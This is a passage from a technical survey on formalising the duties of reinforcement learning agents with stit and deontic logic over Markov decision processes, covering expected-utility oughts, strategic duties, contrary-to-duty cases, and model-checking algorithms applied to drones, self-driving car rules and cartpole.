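Makarova and Abbas instead use *cylinder sets*, each of which contains all the histories that share a given finite beginning. The probability of a cylinder set is the product of the probabilities of the steps in that beginning. If the robot always goes, the set of histories that begin dock, ward, ward has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. *Positivity-hardness results on Markov decision processes* (2023) uses Carathéodory's extension theorem to extend these probabilities to a measure on all the sets that can be built from cylinder sets by complements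 and countable unions. The expected value of a run is the integral of Value with respect to this measure. For discounted rewards, it equals the sum over t of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t, and each expected reward depends only on finite beginnings.

Makarova and Abbas write Pr(L|m) for the probability of a set L of histories through m, but they do not mention a policy. As Forejt and colleagues point out, a probability space over runs exists only once a policy has fixed all the choices. Without one, histories that differ in the robot's own later choices each count in full. In the table above, the chances of the three histories that start with waiting add up to 2, and those of the five that start with going add up to 1.2, so these numbers are not probabilities.

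This can lead to wrong duties. EAU uses the plain sum over histories whenever later choices make no difference to the expected value. Take the five-history tree, in which the agent either bets at once (K2, worth 7.5) or waits (K1) and then abstains (K3) or bets (K4). Change the prizes so that K4 is worth 7 whether the coin lands heads or tails. K3 is also worth 7, so the later choice no longer matters and the plain sum applies. It gives K1 a quality of 1 × 7 + 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 7 = 14, and waiting beats betting. But an agent that waits is certain to get 7. The recursion gives the right answer here, and so does a definition that names the policy:

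Q(K) = max over policies π of the expected value, under π, of a run that starts with K.

### Choices that never end

The recursion for Q stops only when no later choice matters. The nurse robot never reaches such a point, because it can always end up back at the dock, choosing between waiting and going. The recursion also does not determine Q by itself, because it contains no rewards. In an endless tree, assigning every action a quality of 50 would satisfy the recursion everywhere.

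Discounting solves this problem. After n steps, the remaining rewards can change the value of a history by at most γⁿ⁺¹(R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ), where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest rewards. For the robot this is 40 × 0.9ⁿ⁺¹, which is below 0.01 after 78 steps. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas allow for this in practice by accepting a small difference ε between the later choices. Building the tree that far would be impractical, since it already has 17,711 moments at the tenth step. Because of the correspondence with the MDP, value iteration can find the same best actions without the tree, by repeatedly updating two numbers, one for each state.

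Without discounting, duties can disappear. Suppose a robot holding a parcel can *deliver* it, which has reward 10 and ends the run, or *wait*, which has reward 0 and leaves it with the same choice. With γ = 1, the value V of holding the parcel satisfies V = max{10, V}, which is true for every V ≥ 10. Even at the correct solution, V = 10, waiting ties with delivering because the robot can always deliver later, so it never has a duty to deliver. It could wait forever, taking a best action each time, and end up with nothing. With γ = 0.9, the equation becomes V = max{10, 0.9V}, whose only solution is V = 10. Waiting is then worth 9, so the robot ought to deliver.

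Forejt and colleagues avoid the same problem when they compute policies that maximise the probability of reaching a target. Their value-iteration algorithm changes the action in a state only if the new action is strictly better, so it never replaces a useful action with one that has the same value but only causes delay.

### Two readings of a probability bound

If the nurse robot's first action is *go*, it reaches the ward at once with probability 0.8. Otherwise it is back at the dock, where it might try again or wait forever. Depending on those later choices, the probability that it eventually reaches the ward can be anything from 0.8 to 1. So P≥0.9(F ward) is true or false only once we have a rule about later choices.

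On the *open* reading, which the 2022 paper uses, later choices are not fixed, and the bound must hold under every continuation. A lower bound holds if the minimum probability over all continuations satisfies it, and an upper bound holds if the maximum does. The minimum after *go* is 0.8, so *go* does not guarantee P≥0.9(F ward), and the robot has no duty to see to it.

On the *fixed* reading, one chooses a policy and then checks the formula in the resulting Markov chain. Under the optimal policy, the robot goes whenever it is at the dock. The chance of failing k times in a row is 0.2ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows, so the robot reaches the ward with probability 1 and P≥0.9(F ward) is true. Makarova and Abbas used this reading in 2025, so in their account an agent has a duty if its optimal policy produces a chain that satisfies the formula. They write the duty as ⊗[α cstit: φ], the same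 notation that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used in 2022 with the open reading. The robot therefore lacks the duty ⊗[α cstit: P≥0.9(F ward)] by the 2022 account but has it by the 2025 account. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2024 paper prevents this confusion by using a separate operator for duties that depend on a whole policy.

A single bound that holds under every continuation also holds under the optimal one. For such bounds, every duty on the open reading is also a duty on the fixed reading, which may add others. This is not true of negated bounds. On the open reading, ¬P≥0.9(F ward) means only that *some* continuation falls short of 0.9, and after *go* there is one. So the robot ought to see to it that ¬P≥0.9(F ward) on the open reading, but that P≥0.9(F ward) on the fixed reading.

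This affects real output, such as the duty ⊗[α cstit: ¬P≤0.6(F goal)], which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2022 tool produced for an agent in a small grid world. On the open reading, this duty requires only that some continuation would make reaching the goal more than 60% likely, although it looks like a duty to make it that likely. This weaker requirement explains why, as they note, the agent can meet the duty whatever it does first.

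The difference between states and moments also matters here. Applying the open reading to *go* means removing *wait* at the root but leaving it available on later visits to the dock. An implementation that deleted *wait* from the dock state would force the robot to go on every visit, raising the minimum probability of reaching the ward from 0.8 to 1. Giving the MDP a separate copy of the starting state avoids this.

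The appropriate reading depends on what the open choices represent. Forejt and colleagues list several possibilities, including an environment whose behaviour is unknown, the order in which parallel processes run, and the options of a controller. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe how the field began by verifying randomised algorithms and later moved towards synthesising policies, especially for robots. When the open choices belong to an attacker or an unpredictable scheduler, it makes sense to require a bound to hold whatever the attacker or scheduler does. When they belong to the robot itself, the open reading requires the bound to hold even if the robot waits at the dock forever for no reason. This is too pessimistic as a prediction, but it is useful to somebody who might change the robot's policy after its first action and wants to know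 what that action secures by itself.

The fixed reading applies only to the PCTL formula inside the duty operator. Building the tree from the Markov chain would leave the agent with one action at each moment, and that action would automatically be best. A robot whose policy is to always wait would then have a duty to wait. The best policy therefore has to come from the full MDP, where the agent still has alternative actions.

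### Strategies and action types

The tree allows more strategies than the MDP policies π(s), which depend only on the current state. A strategy in the tree chooses an action at each moment, so the robot can go on its first visit to the dock and wait on its second. This extra freedom does not raise the maximum discounted reward, because the same actions are optimal on every visit to a state. Forejt and colleagues similarly report that policies that depend only on the state can always attain the maximum and minimum probabilities of reaching a target.

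Whether a policy can depend on more than the current state can matter when an agent has to combine a reward with a constraint. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider letting their drone fly over the playground if it visits a checkpoint where its cargo is inspected. Among policies that depend only on the current cell, one that visits the checkpoint has an expected utility below 40, compared with just under 120 for one that avoids the playground. They note that visiting the checkpoint would be better if the drone could change its policy afterwards and take a faster northern route. The drone can do this in the tree, because the moments after the checkpoint are different from those before it.

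The tree also loses the names of the actions. In an MDP, *go* is the same action on every visit to the dock. In a basic stit model, going is a different set of histories on each visit, and nothing marks these sets as instances of one kind of action. Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, trace this to a tradition that focuses on what an agent brings about instead of the actions it performs, and they add action types to the models. For this reason, Makarova and Abbas consider models with types a better translation of MDPs. The type of each action token is the MDP action it came from.

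Types give an MDP policy a direct counterpart in the tree. The policy "Go whenever you are at the dock" selects the token of type *go* at every moment when the agent is at the dock. Without types, one can only list the token chosen at each moment, and the tree doesn't show whether two choices follow the same rule.

Types do not change which duties the expected ought generates, since its truth condition uses only sets of histories. Suppose the robot could leave the dock by pushing the door or by pressing a button, with the same chance of success. The two actions would always tie in expected utility and guarantee the same PCTL formulas about where the robot goes. If it matters which action the robot uses, perhaps because pushing the door wakes a patient, the designer has to record the difference in the states. Types do affect what an agent can do knowingly. A robot that cannot tell which visit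 to the dock it is on can still choose to go, but it cannot pick out a particular token of that action.

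## Duties of one choice and duties of a whole policy

A reinforcement learning agent follows a whole policy, but the expected ought ⊗ gives it duties based only on its present action. The definition also treats the agent's future in two different ways. An action's quality is calculated as if the agent were sure to make the best later choices, but what the action guarantees depends on all the later choices, including the bad ones. In 2024, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set out to remove this mismatch.

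A small change to the five-history tree brings it out. At m the agent can bet at once (K2) or wait (K1), and after waiting it can abstain (K3) or bet on a biased coin (K4). Raise the prize for abstaining from 7 to 10 and leave the rest alone:

Q(K3) = 10 and Q(K4) = 6.8
Q(K1) = 1 × max{10, 6.8} = 10
Q(K2) = 7.5

Waiting is now the only best action, and it is best only because the agent can abstain afterwards. The agent acquires a duty to see to A, "the agent abstains", only at m′. It has no such duty at m, because K1 also contains the two histories on which it waits and then bets.

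Designers want to know an agent's duties before they deploy it, and many of those duties concern distant goals. Suppose a drone that never slips is twelve moves from the hospital. Its best action is to fly towards the hospital, but it could still turn back after one move, or even after eleven. So until it is one move away, it has no momentary duty to reach the hospital with any positive probability.

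### What a strategy guarantees

In the chapter *Strategic Oughts* (2001), Horty defines a strategy as a function from moments to actions available at those moments. If an agent follows a strategy π from m onwards, some histories through m remain possible and the rest do not. Call the set of those that remain Adm_m(π), the histories that π admits. The strategic stit then has the same form as cstit, with a strategy in place of an action:

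by following π from m, α strategically sees to it that A if and only if Adm_m(π) ⊆ |A|_m.

If A contains a probability bound, the relevant probability is the one in the Markov chain that π induces.

This definition mentions π because a history doesn't reveal which strategy an agent is following. An agent that bets at once may have planned to abstain at m′ or to bet there, and its history is the same either way. The strategic ought avoids this difficulty, since it concerns only the optimal strategies, those with the highest expected value from m:

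m/h ⊨ ⊗[α sstit: A] if and only if every optimal strategy at m guarantees A.

In the altered tree, waiting and then abstaining admits only h1 and is worth 10. Waiting and then betting is worth 6.8, and betting at once is worth 7.5. Waiting and then abstaining is therefore the only optimal strategy, and it guarantees A, so the agent has a strategic duty at m to abstain. Likewise, the distant drone has a strategic duty to reach the hospital.

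Every optimal strategy starts with a best action, so the optimal strategies guarantee whatever all the best actions guarantee. The agent therefore keeps its momentary duties and gains others. Negated probability bounds are again the exception. "Ought implies can" also still holds, but "can" now means that the agent has a strategy that guarantees A if the agent follows it.

### Professor Procrastinate

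Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether that proviso is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the standard example to Holly Goldman in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave a well-known version in 1986. A student asks Professor Procrastinate to review a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job. If she declines, the student finds a mediocre reviewer and gets a second-rate job. If she agrees and doesn't write the review, the student gets no job. Should she agree, given that she is able to write the review but would not write it if she agreed?

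Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists think she should decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed.

The altered tree has the same structure. Waiting corresponds to agreeing, abstaining to writing the review, and betting at once to declining. Suppose the agent would bet on the biased coin if it waited. An actualist then values waiting at 6.8, so tells the agent to bet at once, which is worth 7.5. A possibilist values waiting at 10, so tells the agent to wait.

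The strategic ought is possibilist, giving the agent a duty to wait and a duty to abstain afterwards. EAU was already possibilist about the present action, since Q(K1) assumes the best later choice whether or not the agent will make it. The strategic operator extends this to the rest of the plan. Horty's dominance ought, by contrast, yields no duty either way for the present choice in Procrastinate. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0, the choice has the same values as Horty's gambling case, and neither action dominates. Among strategies, however, agreeing and then writing the review has the single value 10 and dominates both alternatives.

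### The case for each side

The dispute grew out of a problem in deontic logic that Hector-Neri Castañeda raised in 1968, when he argued that utilitarianism is incoherent. Suppose the best thing a teacher can do is open the window and shut the door. Then the teacher ought to do each. But if an act is obligatory only when it is better than every alternative, each act must be better than the other, which is impossible. Lars Bergström replied that acts an agent can perform together are not alternatives. Stit logic builds in this reply, because the actions available at a moment never overlap. "Opens the window" and "shuts the door" can both be true of a single action.

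The reply doesn't settle what happens when the two acts come at different times and the agent would do only one of them. Actualists hold that Procrastinate ought to agree and review, because doing both would have the best outcome. But they also hold that it is not the case that she ought to agree, because agreeing would have a bad outcome. Nair (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Ethics*, points out that this violates deontic inheritance, the familiar principle that if *p* entails *q* and *p* is obligatory, then so is *q*. On their view she also ought to decline, which she can't do if she agrees and reviews. Actualism can still be consistent. Lou Goble's logic, which Nair describes, gives up inheritance and allows such conflicts, but it never makes the same thing both obligatory and forbidden.

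Another odd feature of Goble's logic is that behaving badly can give someone a duty he would otherwise lack. Nair illustrates this with a guest invited to a wedding. From best to worst, the outcomes are accepting and behaving, declining and behaving, accepting and misbehaving, and declining and misbehaving. The guest declines, but he would have misbehaved if he had gone. If he behaves at home, he ought to have declined. If he misbehaves at home, he ought to have accepted, since misbehaving at the wedding is slightly better.

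Possibilists avoid these results and don't let Procrastinate escape a duty by pointing to her own laziness. But in a harsher version of the story, the student commits suicide after failing to get any job. Possibilists still hold that Procrastinate ought to agree, even though agreeing will bring about the worst outcome. A friend who knew her habits would surely tell her to decline.

Fred Feldman answers the point about the friend by distinguishing good advice from true advice. If a child always does the opposite of what he is told, and hundreds of lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left, even though he ought to turn right. This works for the child, but Feldman thereby concedes that it may be wrong to tell an agent what his possibilist duty is, which is awkward for a theory meant to guide action.

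Other possibilists answer the disaster objection with conditional duties. Procrastinate ought to agree, but *given that she won't write the review*, she ought to decline. A conditional strategic ought could express this by considering only the strategies that satisfy the condition and requiring what the best of them guarantee. In the altered tree, given that the agent never abstains, the remaining strategies are worth 7.5 and 6.8, so it ought to bet at once. This is also the actualist's advice, but as a conditional duty it no longer conflicts with the unconditional duty to wait.

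An agent's duties depend partly on which courses of action count as options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman distinguished two kinds of ability. Procrastinate has step-by-step ability, because she can agree, and once she has agreed she can write the review. But she may be unable to *secure* the review now, if nothing she wants or intends today would get her to write it later. Goldman thought a moral principle should cover only what agents can secure, since they can make no practical use of other instructions. Philosophers who adopt something close to this test are called securitists. The strategic ought requires only step-by-step ability.

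For an artificial agent, the answer seems to depend on who can still change the later choices. An engineer who chooses the whole policy can repair the professor's defect, so a duty to wait and then abstain is good advice for that engineer. But if the engineer controls only the choice at m, and another supplier's component controls the choice at m′ and always bets, following the possibilist duty to wait would lower the expected value from 7.5 to 6.8. In that case, the engineer should remove abstaining from the model's options, after which the strategic ought also recommends betting at once.

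Removing an option in this way is reasonable for a component that nobody can alter. It would be too lenient on Procrastinate, who could write the review but won't. Learned policies fall in between, because training often stops before the policy is optimal, but someone could resume it. The strategic ought describes what an optimal agent would guarantee, and an agent with an imperfect policy may do harm by following only the first step of the optimal one.

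### When optimal policies tie

The strategic ought holds for A only if *every* optimal policy guarantees A. The checking algorithm that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published in 2024 tests the formula on only one optimal policy, so it can report a duty that the agent doesn't have.

Suppose a drone at a junction can fly *east* through a checkpoint or *west* along an ordinary street. Either way the hospital is two moves away, and the drone never slips. With the rewards and discount factor of the toy city, a cell two moves from the hospital has a value of 79.1, so both policies are optimal.

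| | Always *east* | Always *west* |
|---|---|---|
| Value at the junction | 79.1 | 79.1 |
| Probability of ever visiting the checkpoint | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of reaching the hospital | 1 | 1 |

If the algorithm keeps *east*, it reports that the drone ought to visit the checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. If it keeps *west*, it reports that the drone ought to avoid the checkpoint with probability at least 0.9. By the definition, the drone has neither duty, but it has a duty to reach the hospital. Listing the drone's actions in a different order could change which checkpoint duty the algorithm reports.

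The algorithm does not miss a duty, because if every optimal policy guarantees A, so does the one it keeps. But it can report a duty that doesn't exist when several policies tie for optimal, so a report that a duty is present needs a further check in those cases. Ties are common on grids, where different routes often have the same length.

Checking every optimal policy would be slow, because a map with twenty independent two-way ties has over a million of them. For a single probability bound, it is faster to delete every action that is not Bellman-optimal in its state, then compute the minimum and maximum probability over the remaining policies. Any policy that uses only Bellman-optimal actions is optimal, so a lower bound is a duty exactly when the minimum meets it, and an upper bound is a duty exactly when the maximum meets it. At the junction, the probability of visiting the checkpoint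 ranges from 0 to 1, which rules out both false reports.

### Duties that follow a broken duty

A *contrary-to-duty* obligation applies when an agent has broken, or is going to break, another duty. Chisholm's example from 1963 is still the standard test for a deontic logic:

1. A man ought to go to help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
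4. He doesn't go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others, but standard deontic logic can't preserve both properties. The most natural way to write them is O(go), O(go → tell), ¬go → O¬tell and ¬go. Together, these formulas imply both O(tell) and O¬tell, which are inconsistent in that logic. Writing the third sentence as O(¬go → ¬tell) removes the contradiction but makes the sentence redundant, because it already follows from O(go).

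Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, notes that the original story makes most sense if the telling comes before the going. The man is then in the professor's position. He can tell his neighbours he is coming and then stay at home, which is the worst outcome. Suppose telling and going is worth 10, going without telling 6, doing neither 4, and telling without going 0. His optimal strategy is to tell them and go, so he has a strategic duty to tell them. But given that he won't go, he ought not to tell them, since 4 is better than 0.

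Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, use the term factual detachment for the step from this conditional duty and the fact that he won't go to an outright duty. Deontic detachment is the rival step from "he ought to go" and "given that he goes, he ought to tell them" to "he ought to tell them". Accepting both steps gives the man contradictory duties. The strategic ought supports deontic detachment as long as he can still go. If the bridge to the neighbours' village collapses, he has to stay at home, only the outcomes worth 4 and 0 remain, and he has an outright duty to keep quiet.

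The case is simpler when the remedy comes *after* the breach, as when someone robs a neighbour and ought then to give the money back. EAU reassesses the agent's options at every moment, so the later duty needs no special operator, but it does need graded values. If a faultless history had value 1 and every other history had value 0, all options would tie after the robbery and the robber would have no duty to repay. Pigozzi and van der Torre make a similar complaint about standard deontic logic, which divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal although many situations call for a choice between violations. They cite cottage regulations under which there should be no fence, any fence should be white, and a fence that isn't white should be black. Ranking the possible outcomes takes at least four levels.

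Reassessing the agent's duties after the breach is too late if the breach and the remedy belong to the same choice. In James Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer, nobody should kill, but anyone who does should do it gently. The killing is over by the next moment, so this case requires a conditional ought that selects the best of the actions that guarantee a killing.

### Is a slip a violation?

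Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's drone example raises a different difficulty, because chance can move the drone off its route. Suppose that at the start the drone ought to reach the checkpoint next with at least 70% probability. It heads for the checkpoint but slips into the cell to the north. From there it ought to return to the start with at least 60% probability, which looks like a duty to make up for a failure. It can meet this duty because a move succeeds 70% of the time.

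But the drone has broken no duty. It had a duty to give itself a 0.7 chance of reaching the checkpoint, and it did so by choosing the right direction. Slipping would break an outright duty to *be* at the checkpoint next, but the drone has no such duty because none of its actions guarantees arrival. In EAU, chance alone never makes an agent break a duty. The duty to return is an ordinary duty that applies in the northern cell.

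A drone that *chooses* to fly north breaks its duty even if it happens to slip to the checkpoint, because the chance of that is only 0.1. An operator who logged every arrival in the northern cell as a violation would accuse a faultless drone on one departure in ten, and would never accuse a drone that chose north but slipped to the checkpoint.

Something may seem to have gone wrong even after an innocent slip. Horty's agentless ought can express this only when evaluated at the start. If the drone reaches the checkpoint next on all the best histories, then at the start it ought to be that the drone does so, even on a history where it slips. Once the drone is in the northern cell, that ought no longer holds, because the drone can no longer be at the checkpoint at that moment. EAU has no agentless ought, so the closest it comes to expressing that something has gone wrong is the lower value of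 the remaining histories.

The drone that slipped north and the one that chose north are now in the same state of the MDP, so they have the same duties. If only the one that chose north should report a fault to its operator, the designer has to split the northern cell into two states, as with the robot that owed an apology at its dock. To label these states, the designer could use a proposition V, which Pasotti describes from other deontic logics. V means "a violation has occurred" and, on one optional principle, stays true once it becomes true. For the drone, V has to depend on the action it took rather than the cell it reached.

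*Deontic Challenges Combined with ASP Planning* (Schmitt, 2025) studies contrary-to-duty obligations in an extended version of FrozenLake, a grid world where an agent can also slide onto a tile it didn't choose. The designer again has to decide what triggers the secondary duty. If standing on a forbidden tile triggers it, an agent that slid there incurs the duty just as one that walked there does. This trigger suits a duty to leave the tile, but not a penalty.

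## Checking which duties a system has

The toy city is small enough to check by hand, but a designer whose model has thousands of states needs a program to decide whether an agent has a given duty. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can already decide whether a model satisfies a PCTL formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore had to add only the deontic part, which finds the best actions or the best policy and removes the alternatives before calling the model checker.

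### The procedure

To check a strategic duty ⊗[α sstit: φ], the algorithm that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas published in 2024 takes three steps:

1. Use value iteration to find an optimal policy of the MDP.
2. Delete every action that the policy doesn't take, which leaves a Markov chain.
3. Call Storm to decide whether φ is true in that chain. If it is, the agent has the duty.

Let φ be P≥0.75(G ¬playground). When the drone is at the corner with its original rewards, value iteration selects *ahead*, so the algorithm deletes *around*. In the remaining chain, the drone stays out of the playground with probability only 0.125, so it doesn't have a duty to satisfy φ. It does have a duty to *enter* the playground with probability at least 0.8, which the designer didn't intend. If the designer adds a penalty of 10 for the playground, value iteration selects *around*, the probability of staying out rises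 to 0.875, and the drone has a duty to satisfy φ. In a larger chain, the model checker finds such probabilities by solving a system of linear equations, one for each state.

A duty about a single choice, ⊗[α cstit: φ], leaves later choices open. The 2022 algorithm finds all the best first actions and builds a copy of the model for each, in which that action is the only one available at the start. PRISM checks φ in every copy, and the agent has the duty only if φ holds in all of them. Value iteration stops when its numbers have nearly settled, so the computed values of two equally good actions may differ in the ninth decimal place. A program that keeps only the action with the highest computed value would drop one of them, and could then report a duty that the agent doesn't have.

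DAU has no probabilities, so in 2021 Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared actions by their ranges of possible values. Their algorithm finds the lowest and highest value that a run can have after each first action. It discards an action if another action's lowest value is above that action's own highest, and passes the rest to the model checker nuXmv. The formulas are in CTL*, a temporal language that uses "on every path" and "on some path" where PCTL uses a probability. When values are discounted sums, value iteration finds the highest by treating chance as under the agent's control. Running it again with the weights negated gives the lowest.

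This comparison is coarser than Horty's. In the earlier example, studying is worth 4 or 8, depending on the examiner, and slacking is worth 1 or 6. Studying is better with either examiner, so it dominates. If the model treats the examiner as chance, the algorithm compares only the ranges 4 to 8 and 1 to 6. These overlap, so it keeps both actions and finds no duty to study. Keeping too many actions can only remove duties, so every duty the algorithm reports is genuine, but it can miss some. An agent is permitted to see to A if it has no duty to see to ¬A, so the algorithm reports every genuine permission, but a missed duty can make it also report one that does not hold in Horty's theory.

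### Safety rules for self-driving cars

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas developed the DAU algorithm while studying Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. Mobileye proposed RSS as a way to prevent all accidents, provided every car follows it. The rules include "do not hit someone from behind" and "right-of-way is given, not taken". Shea-Blymyer and Abbas formalised four of the six rules and set the other two aside as too vague, including one that requires a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

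Even the simplest rule has two plausible translations. Let *hit* mean that the car hits someone from behind. The duty ⊙[α cstit: ¬hit] requires the car to guarantee that this doesn't happen. It lapses whenever no action can guarantee that, which is nearly always the case over a long drive. The alternative, ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: hit]], requires only that the car refrain from guaranteeing a collision. This duty can still apply on a long drive, but it is very weak. A car that takes a 99% risk of a collision complies with it, because the car still misses in one possible future. DAU has no duty between these two, whereas EAU could require the car to keep the probability of *hit* below some bound.

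The rule about right-of-way caused more trouble. At first, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas required each car to see to it that it either stays put or has right-of-way from everybody. If a car slides on a wet road and cannot stay put, but still has this duty, then it ought to see to it that everybody gives way, which is unreasonable. They therefore changed the rule to "always, if nobody has granted the car right-of-way, it does not proceed". But this is equivalent to "always, the car has right-of-way or does not proceed", so the same conclusion follows. In both versions, the sliding car is protected by "ought implies can". If it cannot make the others give way, it has no duty to do so, and therefore no longer has the original duty either.

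Under another rule, a car changing lanes need not wait forever for a perfect gap. The 2020 paper turned this into a duty to refrain from waiting. The 2021 paper turned it into a permission, so a cautious car may still wait.

The best-known result of the study concerns accidents between *other* cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for avoiding collisions between itself and another car. But if a car brakes repeatedly, the car behind may do the same, and a third car may run into the second. Let *crash* be an accident of this sort. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas read [α dstit: crash] as "α facilitates the crash", and [α dstit: ¬[α dstit: crash]] as "α refrains from facilitating it". In stit logic, refraining from refraining is the same as doing:

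[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: crash]]] ↔ [α dstit: crash].

RSS allows a car to refrain from refraining, so they conclude that it allows a car to facilitate accidents.

That is a fair criticism of RSS, but the formula doesn't fit the example. [α dstit: crash] requires α's action to guarantee the crash whatever the other drivers do. Braking doesn't guarantee it, because the third driver might have kept a safe distance. As with the gunman and the gust of wind, the logic implies that the braking car did not see to the crash. Braking makes the crash more likely, and only a probabilistic logic can express that. The rule about avoidable accidents, which the formalisation leaves out, might also forbid such braking if read broadly.

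### Duties left over from yesterday

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that DAU does not in general support the intuitive inference that someone who ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today, ought to go tomorrow. Suppose that visiting today is worth 10 and visiting tomorrow is worth 8. If never visiting is worth less than 10, visiting today is the only optimal action, so the agent ought to visit today or tomorrow. Now suppose the agent stays at home today. If never visiting is worth 3, it ought to go tomorrow. If never visiting is worth 9, perhaps because the relative's children arrive tomorrow, it ought to stay away.

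Some patterns hold in every model. If an agent ought to see to it that A is true at the next moment, *and it acts optimally now*, then at the next moment it ought to see to A. This result is weaker than it looks, because the optimal action guarantees that A will be true at the next moment. By then A is settled, and an agent ought to see to everything that is settled. To cover agents that act wrongly, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas add an assumption about the model, which is roughly that whenever the agent rules out one of two options and can still guarantee the other, all its best actions guarantee the other. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, but a designer can use it to check whether the values make late performance better than none.

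### A published highway controller

In 2004, Alain Girault designed a controller for cars that merge onto a highway, cruise and exit, and showed that no collisions occur if every car uses it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas modelled the controller as a small automaton with weights on its transitions, and allowed for reckless cars that don't use it. Model checking showed that the car has no duty to avoid collisions, even at the next step, unless it has already given up on entering the highway. This is because no action guarantees that another car won't hit it.

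They then tried a conditional duty: *given that* no collision ever happens, the car ought to see to it that none happens. This failed as well, although it sounds almost like a tautology. In their definition, the condition affects only which actions count as best. For the duty to hold, those actions must still rule out a collision on all their histories, including those on which the condition is false.

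In a modified automaton, a collision occurs only if the car refuses to yield and the other driver is aggressive. When yielding had a high weight, the car had a duty to avoid a collision at the next step. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the weights so that not yielding was also optimal, the car lost this duty and gained a permission to drive aggressively, although the two cars' possible movements had not changed. They chose both sets of weights to show this contrast, so the study demonstrates the method but is not evidence about the duties of any real car.

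### Searching for duties that interest a designer

A designer has to give a model checker a formula to check, and may not think of the right one. Listing all of an agent's duties is impractical, because even a low limit on length can allow over 100,000 formulas. The tool that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas built in 2022 searches for duties that a particular person finds interesting. It uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising a function that takes a lot of time or effort to evaluate. Here, each evaluation is a score from 0 to 100 given by the person. A statistical model predicts the scores of untried formulas, and a genetic algorithm uses these predictions to generate new candidates. The model checker rejects candidates that aren't duties of the agent, and the person scores the most promising one that remains.

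Four computer science graduate students who knew formal logic and MDPs tried the tool on "cliff-world", a grid with a start, a goal, two wall cells and a cliff that ends the run. Moves slip as often as the drone's do. Each student scored ten random valid duties to start the search, then took part in 20 rounds of optimisation. Finally, each scored ten duties from the tool mixed with ten random ones.

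| | Duties from the tool | Random duties |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 66.38 | 12.50 |
| Standard deviation | 20.89 | 22.04 |
| Share of the highest-scoring quarter | 95% | 5% |
| Share of the lowest-scoring quarter | 5% | 95% |

The random duties were a weak baseline because most of them were trivial. One required the agent to ensure that it was less than 80% likely to stay in a certain wall cell until it reached the cliff, but the agent could never enter that cell. A simple filter could remove such formulas by rejecting any duty that every available action guarantees. The pilot doesn't show how the tool would compare with random duties that passed this filter.

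The statistical model's predictions correlated well with the students' scores over all the duties (0.77), but hardly at all over the duties the tool itself had found (0.16). The model had apparently learned to separate interesting duties from trivial ones, but not to rank the interesting ones. One of the better duties the tool found was to reach cell 15 with probability at least 0.6. This cell is next to the start, on the side away from the cliff, so the duty shows which way the agent prefers to set off. The bound could have been 0.7, because a single move succeeds with that probability.

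Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that cliff-world has no ethical content. The students rated only how interesting the duties were. A more demanding test would be to hide a mistake in the rewards and measure whether people find it sooner with the tool than without it.

### Fifty thousand states

The largest published check of an EAU duty used cartpole, a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used a model with 50,000 states, 15 actions per state and 5 possible transitions per action, for a total of over 3 million transitions. They divided the pole's angle and the cart's position into fifths, labelled the states by these divisions, and wrote 20 PCTL formulas about the labels.

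In the published timings for seven of the formulas, checking whether the agent had the strategic duty took between 20.7 and 25.0 seconds on an old laptop processor. Checking whether it had *some* strategy that would guarantee the formula took between 47 and 63 seconds. The duty was probably quicker to check because the Markov chain of a single policy has fewer than 200,000 transitions.

Checking is therefore fast enough for models of this size, but the experiment shows nothing about the duties of a cartpole agent. One of the timed formulas states that the cart reaches one end of its range with probability below 0.7, and another states that it does so with probability at least 0.7. Exactly one is true in any given Markov chain, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas do not report which. The model came from recorded runs of a random controller. Random pushes soon topple the pole, so these runs probably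 contain little steady balancing, and the model's optimal policy may work poorly on the real cart.

### Having a duty and keeping it

A positive result from any of these algorithms is a fact about the best actions in a model. A trained drone follows whatever policy it has learnt, usually in the form of a neural network, and that policy may not be optimal. To find out whether the drone *keeps* a duty, an engineer has to repeat the check with the trained policy in place of the optimal one. The two checks can combine in four ways:

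| | Trained policy satisfies φ | Trained policy violates φ |
|---|---|---|
| **Optimal policy satisfies φ** | The agent has the duty and keeps it. | The agent has the duty and breaks it. |
| **Optimal policy violates φ** | The agent has no such duty but acts as if it did. | The agent has no such duty and doesn't act as if it did. |

Let φ again be P≥0.75(G ¬playground). With the penalty of 10, the drone has the duty. If its training stopped early and it still chooses *ahead*, it breaks the duty, and further training should help. Without the penalty, a half-trained drone might happen to choose *around*. Its rewards would still favour *ahead*, so further training would tend to make it worse, but an engineer who tested only its behaviour would have no warning of this.

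If the optimal policy fails the check, the designer can change the rewards or, as Makarova and Abbas do, search for another policy that passes. Even if a policy passes, the formula may not express a moral duty, because that depends on what the rewards represent.

### Checking the policy an agent actually follows

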